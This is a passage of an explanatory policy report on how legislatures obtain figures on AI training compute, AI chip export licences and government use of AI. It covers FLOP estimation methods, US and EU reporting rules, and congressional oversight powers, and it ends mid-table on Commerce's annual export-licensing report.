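# Reporting AI compute, sales and government use to legislatures

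## How figures about AI reach a legislature

Legislatures write laws on artificial intelligence, fund it, and supervise the ministries that buy and regulate it. For this they depend on figures that others hold. AI companies know how much computing power they used to train their models, chip makers know what they sold and to whom, and ministries, armed forces and police forces know roughly which AI systems they run. These figures reach a legislature only if a statute requires someone to send them, a committee asks for them, or an official or company volunteers them. Whoever passes them on can delay them, leave out detail or withhold them.

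### What the figures measure

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step such as an addition or a multiplication. The largest training runs use so many that people write the totals as powers of ten, such as 10^26 FLOP, where 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. Legislators want the figure because it is a rough guide to how capable and how expensive a model is, and because some laws use a compute threshold to define a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. A legislature that sets a threshold without these figures cannot tell how many companies the threshold covers.

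AI chips are processors that carry out huge numbers of calculations in parallel, and a large data centre holds many thousands of them. An export licence is government permission to send a controlled item, such as an advanced AI chip, to a foreign buyer. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides whether to grant these licences. Congress wrote the export control statute, but BIS decides each application separately, so legislators have to see what it approved to know what US policy on chips for China is in practice.

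End use is what a buyer does with a chip or a model, and government end use is use by public bodies, including the military, the police and the intelligence services. Legislators have a budgetary reason to ask about it, since a committee that votes money for AI will want to know what the money bought. The use of force is a more serious reason. If a model helps officers plan a strike, the legislators who oversee the armed forces need to know that it does and under what limits. The law firm WilmerHale expects these questions to go to the Department of War (the Pentagon) in 2027 (*The 2026 Midterms And AI*, 2026). Figures also help legislators check an official's account. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a handbook for members and staff, describes oversight as the way Congress makes sure that laws work as intended.

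### The route of one figure

The number of American AI chips that the Commerce Department has approved for buyers in China, for example, starts with companies' licence applications. Each application states the chip, the quantity, the buyer and the intended use, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) largely works from what the applicant wrote.

BIS then holds applications from several companies and can add them up, which no single company can do. When a committee asks, the agency can send the full records or only a total, and it can respond slowly. It also answers to the White House. In mid-November 2026 the White House Counsel, Will Scharf, told agencies to get approval from his office and the Office of Legislative Affairs before agreeing to appear before Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House* (2026).

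If a figure reaches a committee, the chair has the most say over what happens to it. The chair can keep it among members, use it in a closed interview or publish it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records on 19 November 2026 showing approvals for nearly 880,000 chips. The count ran to 11 May, so it was six months old when it was released.

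A committee can also bypass the agency and ask the company directly. National Law Review's *Preparing for Congressional Oversight in the 120th Congress* predicts that investigators will do this if the administration resists, since private parties risk more by refusing. But on 20 November 2026, President Trump issued an executive order telling federal contractors and subcontractors to notify the White House "immediately" of any congressional request about their communications or work with the executive branch, and to follow instructions to withhold communications that officials consider privileged. If a company disobeys, agencies must consider terminating its contracts, suspending it, and debarring it from future contracts, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Places Federal Contractors Between Congress And The Executive Branch* (2026).

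It is hard to say how much this order would stop. Congress could still subpoena a contractor, which would then risk contempt if it refused and lost contracts if it complied. The order sets no deadline for the White House to answer, so a company may hold back a figure while it waits for instructions. MeriTalk's *Trump Contractor Order Draws House Democratic Pushback, Raises Legal Questions* reports that lawyers have also asked whether the order covers communications about export licensing or requests from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office. As worded, the withholding clause covers communications, so a company's sales ledger looks safer to hand over than its correspondence with BIS. The duty to notify is broader and could apply to a request for either.

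Congress can remove some of this discretion by making the handover a legal requirement. It did so for company information collected under the chemical weapons treaty. Under *22 USC 6744*, a committee with jurisdiction gets the information when its chair or its ranking minority member (the senior member from the other party) asks in writing, so the minority party can request it without the chair's consent. Nobody on the committee may disclose the information unless the law allows, so the public normally doesn't see it.

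### Kinds of report

Information reported to a regulator does not necessarily reach the legislature. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to a state office, and legislators learn what that office passes on. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the charter of the White House's AI task force proposes to examine a legal duty on AI laboratories to notify the government of security breaches. Such a duty would likewise inform the executive, and Congress would still have to ask for the information.

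Legislatures usually get figures about AI by asking for them. In late November 2026, Representative Delia Ramirez and 26 other House Democrats wrote to 12 technology contractors of the Department of Homeland Security about their contracts since January 2025, their data-handling policies and their nondisclosure agreements. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects this letter and many others like it. A one-off request can address a current issue precisely, but someone has to know what to ask, and the next letter will probably ask for something slightly different, so the answers seldom show a trend. A standing duty, which is a legal obligation to report at fixed intervals without being asked, produces a series that members can compare from year to year. The first Congresses already used reporting requirements, along with special investigations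 and control of the budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* (2024). The weakness of a standing duty is that its questions are fixed in advance, and AI changes faster than most statutes do.

Reports also differ in their level of detail. An aggregate report gives totals or counts across several companies or agencies without naming them. An itemised report lists each licence, contract or system separately. Suppose BIS told a committee that it had approved forty licences in a quarter. Those licences could be for forty hospitals or for one military supplier, and only an itemised report would show which. Companies and agencies object much less to aggregate reports because they leave out these details.

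If legislators learn of a decision only after the chips have gone or the system is in use, they can criticise it or change the law for next time. Earlier notice gives them a chance to object before it happens. As introduced, the AI OVERWATCH Act, a House bill on chip exports, would have required the Commerce Department to notify committees at least 30 days before approving certain licences (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

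These choices are independent. A legislature could receive a standing, itemised report that arrives too late to matter, or advance notice that covers only one sale. Readers therefore learn very little from being told that "Congress gets a report" unless they also know whether the report recurs, how detailed it is, when it arrives and what it covers.

### Congress and parliaments

In the United States, the president and department heads do not sit in Congress or lose office when they lose a vote there, so Congress relies on its power to compel disclosure. Most committees can subpoena records and witnesses, take depositions, hold public hearings, publish their findings and hold people in contempt. No judge presides, and Holland & Knight's *Warning Signs* (2026) notes that the chair largely decides disputes over scope, deadlines or confidentiality.

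It therefore matters a great deal who chairs a committee. According to the law firm Wiley's *Democrats Win Big* (2026), the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee changed its rules in the current Congress so that its chair can issue subpoenas without a committee vote or the minority's consent. Members of the minority mostly write letters. When Representative Robert Garcia, the top Democrat on the House Oversight Committee, told officials and members of the president's family in November 2026 to preserve documents, Scharf replied that Democrats were not yet in the majority and could not compel anyone. Democrats will take the majority in January, and Arnold & Porter's *Lawyer Up* (2026) warns companies that the voluntary requests of the past two years may come back as subpoenas.

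Congress's power to compel disclosure can be limited by executive privilege, the president's power to keep some deliberations confidential. The Supreme Court has recognised a qualified privilege against Congress, but the two branches disagree about how far it extends. In August 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel took the broad view that the privilege can cover confidential communications between the president, or certain advisers, and people outside government, if they concern official presidential decisions. Only the president can invoke the privilege, as a federal appeals court emphasised in July, so a company cannot claim it on its own behalf. But a dispute over privilege can take a long time to settle in court, and each Congress lasts only two years.

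In a parliamentary system, the government is drawn from the legislature and needs its support to stay in office, and ministers must answer to the house for their departments. Select committees, which are small cross-party groups that examine a department or a subject, call ministers and officials to give evidence. In February 2026, for example, Canada's Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation took questions on national AI strategy from the House of Commons committee on access to information, privacy and ethics, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025). Ministers are under political pressure to give accurate figures, because they would have to refuse in front of colleagues and the press, and may have to resign if they give a false number.

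The same closeness protects ministers, because the governing party usually has the votes to block an inquiry or soften a committee's report. Upper houses can be freer. Australian governments seldom control the Senate, which set up a select committee on AI in March 2024. A joint parliamentary committee then examined how public bodies use AI and reported in February 2025 that departments were adopting it inconsistently and were not transparent enough about decisions that involve algorithms. It recommended a parliamentary oversight committee for AI. This useful work on government end use came from a single inquiry, without an annual return to support it.

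A minister can also report only the information the department holds. Few countries have a frontier developer, and fewer decide who may buy the leading chips. A Canadian or Australian minister could count the AI systems in government offices if parliament insisted, but would have to get figures on an American company's training compute from the company or the US government.

No known legislature receives a regular report covering training compute, chip sales and government use of AI. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world organisation of national parliaments, has recorded parliamentary activity on AI in 68 countries. Its entries for Argentina, Australia and Canada describe bills, inquiries, hearings and requests. One Argentine resolution, still under discussion, would request a one-off report from the Ministry of Security on the structure, functions and tools of its new AI unit. The Union's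 records could easily miss a routine table in a ministry's annual report, so they don't prove that no legislature receives regular figures on all three subjects.

### The position in December 2026

Under the main new instrument in the United States, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, reports go to company board committees rather than to a legislature. President Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI) signed the accord on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company is to have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of the board of directors that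 receives reports from both the team and the auditor.

The Accord's reporting chain ends at the board. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) points out that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Its text states only that turning the measures into law may make sense over time. Trump called the commitments "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). The controls concern cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. A company could keep every promise in the Accord without telling Congress anything about its training compute, customers or government contracts.

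On 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year, and they will aim to have the board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the AI task force, has suggested a somewhat stronger version in which auditors would report to boards and officials could verify the results, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Those officials would be in the executive branch, and the task force's own report, due around the start of February, goes to the president and his chief of staff. But a congressional committee can subpoena the audit reports once they exist, and that may turn out to be the Accord's main value to Congress.

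Control of congressional committees is about to pass to the Democrats, who won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44. The new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging" investigation of Nvidia and the Commerce Department after Nvidia reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had resigned over his relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. Adam Smith, the expected chair of the House Armed Services Committee, wants more public testimony from senior defence officials. Maggie Hassan, who is likely to chair the Senate homeland security committee, has advertised for an adviser on AI security and safety, and some committee leaders have already asked AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress, according to National Law Review's *Business Planning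 Regarding the Coming Congressional Investigations in 2027*.

Investigations like these can obtain much richer records than an aggregate report, but they follow current scandals and depend on which party chairs the committee. The export bills now moving through Congress could outlast both the scandals and a change in party control. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that by 3 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the AI OVERWATCH Act and two other chip measures to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence policy law, though neither chamber had yet passed the final text.

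Nobody has settled which committee should receive figures on AI as a whole. Chip exports fall to House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking, military use to the armed services committees, and much of the work on AI safety to the commerce and science committees. Each is the committee of jurisdiction for part of the subject, which means it is responsible for that part and usually receives confidential reports on it. Senators John Hickenlooper and Chris Van Hollen have proposed new panels to coordinate the work, but Lau and colleagues note that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a select panel in the House to protect their own jurisdiction. The split already has consequences. The House Intelligence Committee was absent when congressional investigators privately interviewed Huang and Nvidia's general counsel on 1 and 2 December, and its senior Democrat, Jim Himes, blamed the committee's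 own chair for the absence.

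## Training compute: what can be counted and who collects it

A company can calculate a model's training compute from the model itself or from the chips that trained it. Both calculations are simple multiplications, but they use different records and involve choices that two honest companies could make differently. The totals can therefore differ by a factor of two or more, and a legislator who sees only the total cannot tell which choices the company made.

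### Two ways to calculate a total

The calculation from the model uses its parameters and its training tokens. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Tokens are the pieces of text, usually words or parts of words, that the model learns from. For most language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing a token takes two, because each parameter is multiplied by a value and the product is added to a sum. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more. Training a model with 4 × 10^11 parameters (400 billion) on 4 × 10^13 tokens (40 trillion) therefore takes about 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, just under 10^26.

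The calculation from the hardware is:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do per second. Utilisation is the share of that peak the chips reach in practice, which is well below 100% because they spend time waiting for data and for one another. If a company runs 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, at 40% utilisation for 90 days, it uses about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

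The first method requires a company's parameter and token counts, which it may want to keep secret because they reveal the model's design. The second requires chip logs and a measurement of utilisation. A cloud provider that rents out the chips holds some of the same records, so it can confirm roughly how much compute a customer used without seeing the model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, lists this kind of outside checking as an advantage of compute as a measure. It also suggests comparing the two methods. If a company's totals for the same training run differ widely, the regulator has a reason to ask why.

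### Where two honest companies would differ

The largest disagreement can come from the parameter count. Many large models have a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token. If the 400-billion-parameter model used 40 billion of them per token, its training would take about 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the earlier figure. Counting only the active parameters is the better method, but if a form asked only for "parameters", some developers would report the total and others the active count.

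Companies also have to agree on what counts as an operation. Chips usually do a multiplication and an addition together as one step. In 2024 BIS, the US export licensing agency, proposed a rule that would have counted that step as two operations. A company that counted it as one would report half as much compute.

The hardware method is also ambiguous. A chip's peak speed depends on how precisely it stores numbers, and manufacturers sometimes quote a higher speed that assumes the chip can skip zeros. Utilisation varies during a run, so one engineer might enter 35% and another 45%, which would put the 90-day example at 2.7 × 10^26 or 3.5 × 10^26. Companies often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. The hardware total includes this repeated work, but the formula based on parameters does not.

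The European Commission (2025) accepts both methods in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that estimates must be accurate to within 30%. That tolerance is sensible for engineering, but near a threshold a company could report 8 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure was slightly above 10^25, the level at which the EU's stricter duties begin. Providers must also keep records of how they made the estimate, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). For a legislature comparing totals over several years, a one-line note of the method would probably be more useful than a tighter margin.

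Companies can also disagree about which computation counts toward a model. A developer may train a small model on the answers of a large one, called distillation, or merge two models into one. Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to changes in a released model's parameters, with specific exclusions. They had little evidence to work from. Among the companies with the new reasoning models, only China's DeepSeek had published much detail about its training, and Erben and colleagues relied partly on informal conversations with company employees.

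### Who has collected the figure

The first US reporting rule came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, general-purpose models with potentially dangerous uses. Until Commerce wrote its own definition, the rule covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. Companies had to report their training activities and plans, who held the finished model, how they protected it, and how it performed in safety tests. Owners of large computing clusters (at least 10^20 operations per second) had to report each cluster's location and computing power. A count based on large clusters can miss compute spread over many sites.

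The list of required information did not expressly include the total compute used. The threshold determined who had to report, so Commerce would have learned that a training run exceeded 10^26 operations but might have had to ask by how much. All of the information went to the executive branch, and section 4.2 did not provide for sending any of it to Congress.

BIS collected the first answers for Commerce through a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. On 11 September, it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). Any company that had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations in the past quarter, or planned one in the next six months, would have had to notify BIS by email. BIS would have replied with detailed questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm that for seven quarters in a row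 before it could stop reporting. The proposal defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, so it included the adjustments that developers make after the main run.

This would have been a standing duty, but the filings would have gone to BIS, and Congress would still have had to ask for them. BIS meant to treat the answers as confidential under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry and forbids disclosing it unless the president finds that secrecy would harm national defence. BIS published little, even in aggregate. It estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds, a range too wide to be of much use to a legislator. It cited the research group Epoch AI to support its statement that 10^26 was above the training compute of virtually every model in use, although it had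 its own survey.

BIS never finished the rule. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 and ordered a freeze on unfinished regulations, which paused the proposal, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next?*. Some Republicans in Congress had already objected that the Defense Production Act was the wrong law for collecting this information. Companies' duty to send in safety test results also ended on 20 January, as IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order* reported. A separate Biden rule also used 10^26 as a threshold, in its case for export controls on models. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing that rule (Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025)).

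The Trump administration's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models" by testing their hacking abilities on classified benchmarks, rather than by compute. Developers can then choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns Congress that this could leave gaps if large developers decline to take part or if agencies define the covered models narrowly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes federal AI governance as executive and voluntary, with binding rules coming from the states and from laws on particular industries. A member of Congress who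 wants a compute total in December 2026 therefore has no regular federal filing to request.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The company developing such a model must test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. It must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page. The law firm Freshfields says the notice includes the estimated compute and may be due before training ends. A company that modifies someone else's model can become responsible for it if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*).

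Members of the European Parliament get much less information than the Commission does. Under Article 52, the Commission has to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. Members can learn from the list how many models the Commission has classified and what they are called, but the Article does not require the Commission to include the models' compute or to send the Parliament copies of the notifications.

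California's SB 53 uses the American figure, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company has to calculate this total to find out whether the law applies to it, but it does not have to report the total, and the law makes no provision for telling legislators how many companies exceed the threshold. Large developers do send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, usually every quarter. The state's anonymised report to its Legislature covers safety incidents.

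### What a single total leaves out

A single figure for a model's training compute usually covers only pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which the model learns from a huge collection of text. Developers then train the model further. In reinforcement learning, for instance, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. Generating the attempts takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and learning from them takes about six more. If the 400-billion-parameter model in the first example generated 10 trillion tokens of attempts and learned from all of them, this stage would add 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That would raise the total from 9.6 × 10^25 to about 1.3 × 10^26, above the 10^26 threshold.

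Whether a regulator learns about this later stage depends on the definition. The BIS proposal and the California law include later training. The EU count includes fine-tuning and the computation a company uses to generate artificial training data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. If a company retrains a model every few weeks, someone also has to decide whether each version is a new model with its own total or the same model with a growing one. Erben and colleagues say this distinction is increasingly hard to make.

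Lists of training compute totals for released models leave out failed runs and experiments. A company may use a large cluster for two months on a training run it then abandons, or test hundreds of small variations before it commits to a design. This omission matters a good deal to a legislator who wants to know how fast a company is progressing, because much of the research happens in experiments, though it hardly matters to one who wants to know which models the public is using.

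Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, also takes computation. It takes about two operations per parameter per token, compared with six in training, so a model will have used as much compute in service as in training once it has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on. A popular model can reach that point quickly. Many current models also produce long chains of reasoning before they answer, and they do better with more compute for that reasoning. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ in ability because one company uses more compute per question.

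Developers also run their own models inside the company to write code, generate training data and do research, sometimes long before release. Anthropic has said that it used its Mythos model widely inside the company during the later stages of the model's development. A training compute total does not show this use, and a regulator that first learns of a model at its release would learn of this use months late.

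### Whether compute is still worth counting

These omissions have led some people to argue that governments should stop relying on compute. Erben and colleagues, who on balance support compute thresholds, accept that the link between pre-training compute and ability has weakened as developers get more of their gains from later training, artificial data and longer reasoning. Better algorithms also let companies reach the same ability with less compute every year. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) concludes that progress will probably still require large training runs but that these may no longer be the main chokepoint, which would weaken any rule that applies only to runs above a certain size. Omaar, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to the rule's compute thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (2024).

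The critics have proposed other measures. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) proposes that governments look at how far an AI system acts without human direction, and the June 2026 executive order uses tests of hacking ability. Both measures are more closely related than compute to the dangers that legislators worry about. But nobody can test a system until it has been built, and the results depend on who runs the tests and how. The benchmarks under the June order are also classified, so most legislators would have trouble judging whether the government had set the threshold in the right place.

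Compute is a practical basis for a threshold because a company can estimate it before training starts, outsiders can check it against chip records, and it tracks cost, so the threshold mostly affects companies that can afford to comply. Erben and colleagues argue that the other available measures do worse in these respects. They recommend using compute only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer examination, and using other tests to find out what those models can do. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) similarly call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

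Much of the criticism also applies less to a report than to a regulation. If a threshold decides who must carry out safety tests, a dangerous model just below it is exempt, which is a serious failure. A legislator reading a compute total has more modest questions, such as how many companies can afford runs of this size and whether they are growing. The total is a reasonably good guide to that, even if it has become a poor guide to what each model can do. A committee that took it as a ranking of danger would be misled, so the report should include test results or at least a warning.

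### What companies could share before and during training

A compute total reported after a model's release comes too late for a government that wants to prepare. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models "before and during training" where appropriate, and to share information that was too sensitive to publish with trusted bodies such as their home governments. They did not specify what they would share. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, suggests a list that includes a run's expected start and end dates, its expected compute in FLOP, a description of the training data, the abilities the company expects the model to have, and the location, ownership and power supply of the cluster. The company would also explain who will test the model, how long they will have, and how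 it will watch for unexpected abilities during training.

Belfield argues for asking for several of these at once, so that officials can check them against one another. The length of a run, its compute and the size of its dataset should be consistent, and together they give a rough idea of how capable the model will be. If a company predicted a modest model from an enormous run, an official would know to ask about it. Reporting should take little work, because a company planning a run this expensive already has this information.

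Companies have a better objection on commercial grounds, because the start date and expected compute would help a competitor guess when a model will appear, how good it will be and what it cost to make. Belfield takes this seriously and would decide item by item which details go to the public and which go only to the government. For a legislative report, disclosing the figures later could remove much of the problem. An expected total is very sensitive before a release and much less so a year later, so a committee could accept an older number if it does not need to act during the training run.

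A reporting rule also has to define when a planned run is definite enough to report. The BIS proposal would have covered any run planned for the next six months. Erben and colleagues propose that companies report a run when they commit resources to pre-training, since by then they have bought or reserved the chips and can estimate the total compute. They add that the EU still needs to clarify how certain a company must be that it will cross the threshold. An earlier deadline gives more warning, but some of the reported runs will later be shrunk or canceled, so a committee should expect the planned and completed totals to differ.

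In an earlier paper, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Belfield describes how notice of this kind could develop into stronger controls. Governments could first require companies to assess the risks before a large training run, and might eventually require approval, as they do for rocket launches. The largest data centres could send anonymised usage reports to auditors, who would look for undeclared large runs. Belfield assumes that progress will keep depending on ever larger runs, and acknowledges that the case for these institutions would be much weaker otherwise.

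In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that developers disclose how the models they use internally relate to their public ones, which tasks those models do, how long they work without human direction, and how much of their work on future models a human expert reviews. The paper also proposes disclosing the share of the company's internal inference that goes to these models, averaged over the month before publication, which could be measured in FLOP, chip-hours or tokens. A rising share may mean that the company is automating more of its research.

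Reporting only the share of computation used on internal models usefully conceals the size of a company's computing budget, but it can also mislead. If the share stays at 50% while the total grows tenfold, the company is using ten times as much computation on internal models. Charnock and colleagues recognise that even a summary could worry competitors into speeding up their own internal research, and they suggest putting the most sensitive figures in private reports to regulators. The quarterly summaries under California's law could include these figures, but the state would have to ask for them because the law doesn't specify what information about internal use the summaries should contain.

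### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

The compute used in large training runs has grown about four- or fivefold a year over the past decade. At that rate it increases tenfold in roughly a year and a half, so a threshold that once covered only the most advanced models soon covers many ordinary ones. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models will exceed such thresholds. When they wrote, in April 2025, about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 FLOP and two exceeded 10^26.

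They first projected that the total computation available for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of an estimate of 3.4-fold growth and the 6.3-fold growth in past training data, with three times as much weight on the first. They then assumed that 40% of the total would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Finally, they divided this training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023, when most training compute went to models close in size to the largest. They ran the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain parts.

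| Models covered | Median forecast | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total by end of 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total by end of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run so far, new models each year | 14 to 16 | 6 to 35 |

The exact numbers are uncertain. Kumar and Manning relied on Epoch AI's database of notable models, which leaves out many smaller ones, so the count above 10^25 may be too low. They took the shares for training and other uses from another forecast. They also warn that the totals do not directly give the number of models a law would cover, because some models will never reach the European or American market and some companies will come under the rules by modifying an existing model. The general pattern, that more new models exceed a fixed threshold each year, is more certain than any of the figures because it follows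 from rapid growth in compute.

This makes it easy for legislators to misread a count of models above a fixed threshold. A rise from two models to 81 could look like a sudden spread of dangerous AI, even though much of the increase would come from more companies buying more chips. The rise could also overwhelm an agency that had hired only enough staff to examine a handful of models.

A threshold tied to the largest run would keep the workload steady, but a company could not tell from its own records whether the law covered it. Somebody would have to collect the largest total and announce either that total or the resulting threshold. The number of runs above the threshold would also stay nearly flat as the industry grew, so it would be a poor measure of growth.

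Regularly revising a fixed number seems more workable. Executive Order 14110 told Commerce to update its definition regularly, and the European Commission can change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation to which the European Parliament can object. To judge such a change, members would need to know how many models each possible threshold would cover. Bommasani and colleagues would also let policymakers replace the measure itself if it stops serving its purpose. Whoever revises the threshold should keep publishing the count under the old one for a few years so that people can compare one year with the next.

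### Figures a legislator could ask for

Four figures would cover most of what a legislator can learn from compute, if each came with a short note on the method and what the company included.

| Figure | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Runs above a threshold | How many runs and companies would a law at this level cover? | Rises every year if the threshold stays fixed |
| Largest run | How far has the frontier moved, and is the threshold still near it? | Always belongs to a single company |
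| Total chip stock | How much could companies train or run if they chose to? | Does not show what they use the chips for |
| Split between research and service | Are companies using their chips to build new models or to serve customers? | Depends on how each company labels its work |

The report should count companies as well as runs, because twelve large runs at one developer call for different laws than one run at each of twelve developers. The count of runs should include failed runs, and the report could list planned runs separately, as the BIS proposal would have done. If the report gave both counts at 10^25 and at 10^26, legislators in Europe and America could compare their figures, and a committee could see how many more companies a lower threshold would cover.

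The size of the largest run is probably the most informative of the four figures. One year's figure shows whether a legal threshold is out of date, and four or five years of figures would show whether growth was slowing. Companies also have the most reason to keep this figure confidential. A range would be nearly as useful, because a committee deciding whether to revise a threshold of 10^26 only needs to know whether the largest run was closer to 10^27 or 10^28.

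A count of the chip stock includes computing capacity that training totals leave out, because the same chips can be used to train a model, run experiments or answer customers' questions. Outside researchers publish estimates of the stock, but companies know their own holdings far better. The report would need a rule on who counts rented chips, since a cloud company and the AI developer renting from it could both include them. It should also convert different chips to a common unit, such as total peak speed at one level of numerical precision, because a new chip may do the work of several old ones.

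The split shows how companies use their stock of chips. Kumar and Manning had to assume a split, but the companies could measure it and report it in chip-hours, which would avoid most of the arguments about how to count an operation. "Research" should include experiments, failed runs and the internal use of models to develop new ones, with that internal use reported on a separate line. If it were included in a general figure for inference, a company could move half its chips from customers to automated research and still report the same number.

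## Chip sales and export licences: what Congress is told

Chips that leave the United States are easier to count than training compute, because sellers need a licence before exporting to some buyers. BIS therefore already knows which AI chips companies want to sell to China, how many, and to whom. Section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets senior members of the relevant committees demand these records, and a 2025 amendment requires Commerce to send Congress some of them every year.

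### The right to ask

Licence applications contain commercial secrets, such as a customer's name and the size of its order, and section 1761(h) keeps them from the public but not from Congress. If the chair or ranking minority member of a committee or subcommittee with jurisdiction asks, Commerce must hand over any information it obtained while administering the export regulations. That includes applications, approvals, the conditions on each licence and the evidence behind the decision, according to the Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute* (2025).

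Members who receive the information must keep it confidential. According to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025), they can release it only if the full committee determines that withholding it is "contrary to the national interest". A ranking member who wants to publish a licence therefore normally needs some of the majority's votes.

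A member can also ask for regular reports. In a letter in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *BIS Oversight Request Renewal* (2023), the committee's ranking member asked BIS for licensing information every three months, including all applications and the names of the companies that applied. This arrangement probably lasts only as long as someone on the committee keeps pressing for it.

### The annual report

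The *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act*, which became Public Law 119-34 on 19 August 2025, requires Commerce to report at least once a year to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee on licence applications for certain foreign buyers. Akin Gump points out that the committees could already request everything in the report. They now receive it without having to know when to ask or what to ask for.

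The law covers a buyer only if it is in Country Group D:5 and on either Commerce's Entity List or its Military End-User List. Country Group D:5 is Commerce's list of countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Entity List names organisations that Commerce considers a risk to national security or foreign policy.

| Part of the report | Contents | Who may see it |
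|---|---|---|
| Each application | Applicant, item and its control number, buyer's name and location, estimated value, decision, date of submission | The two committees |
| End-use checks | Date, location and result of each check | The two committees |
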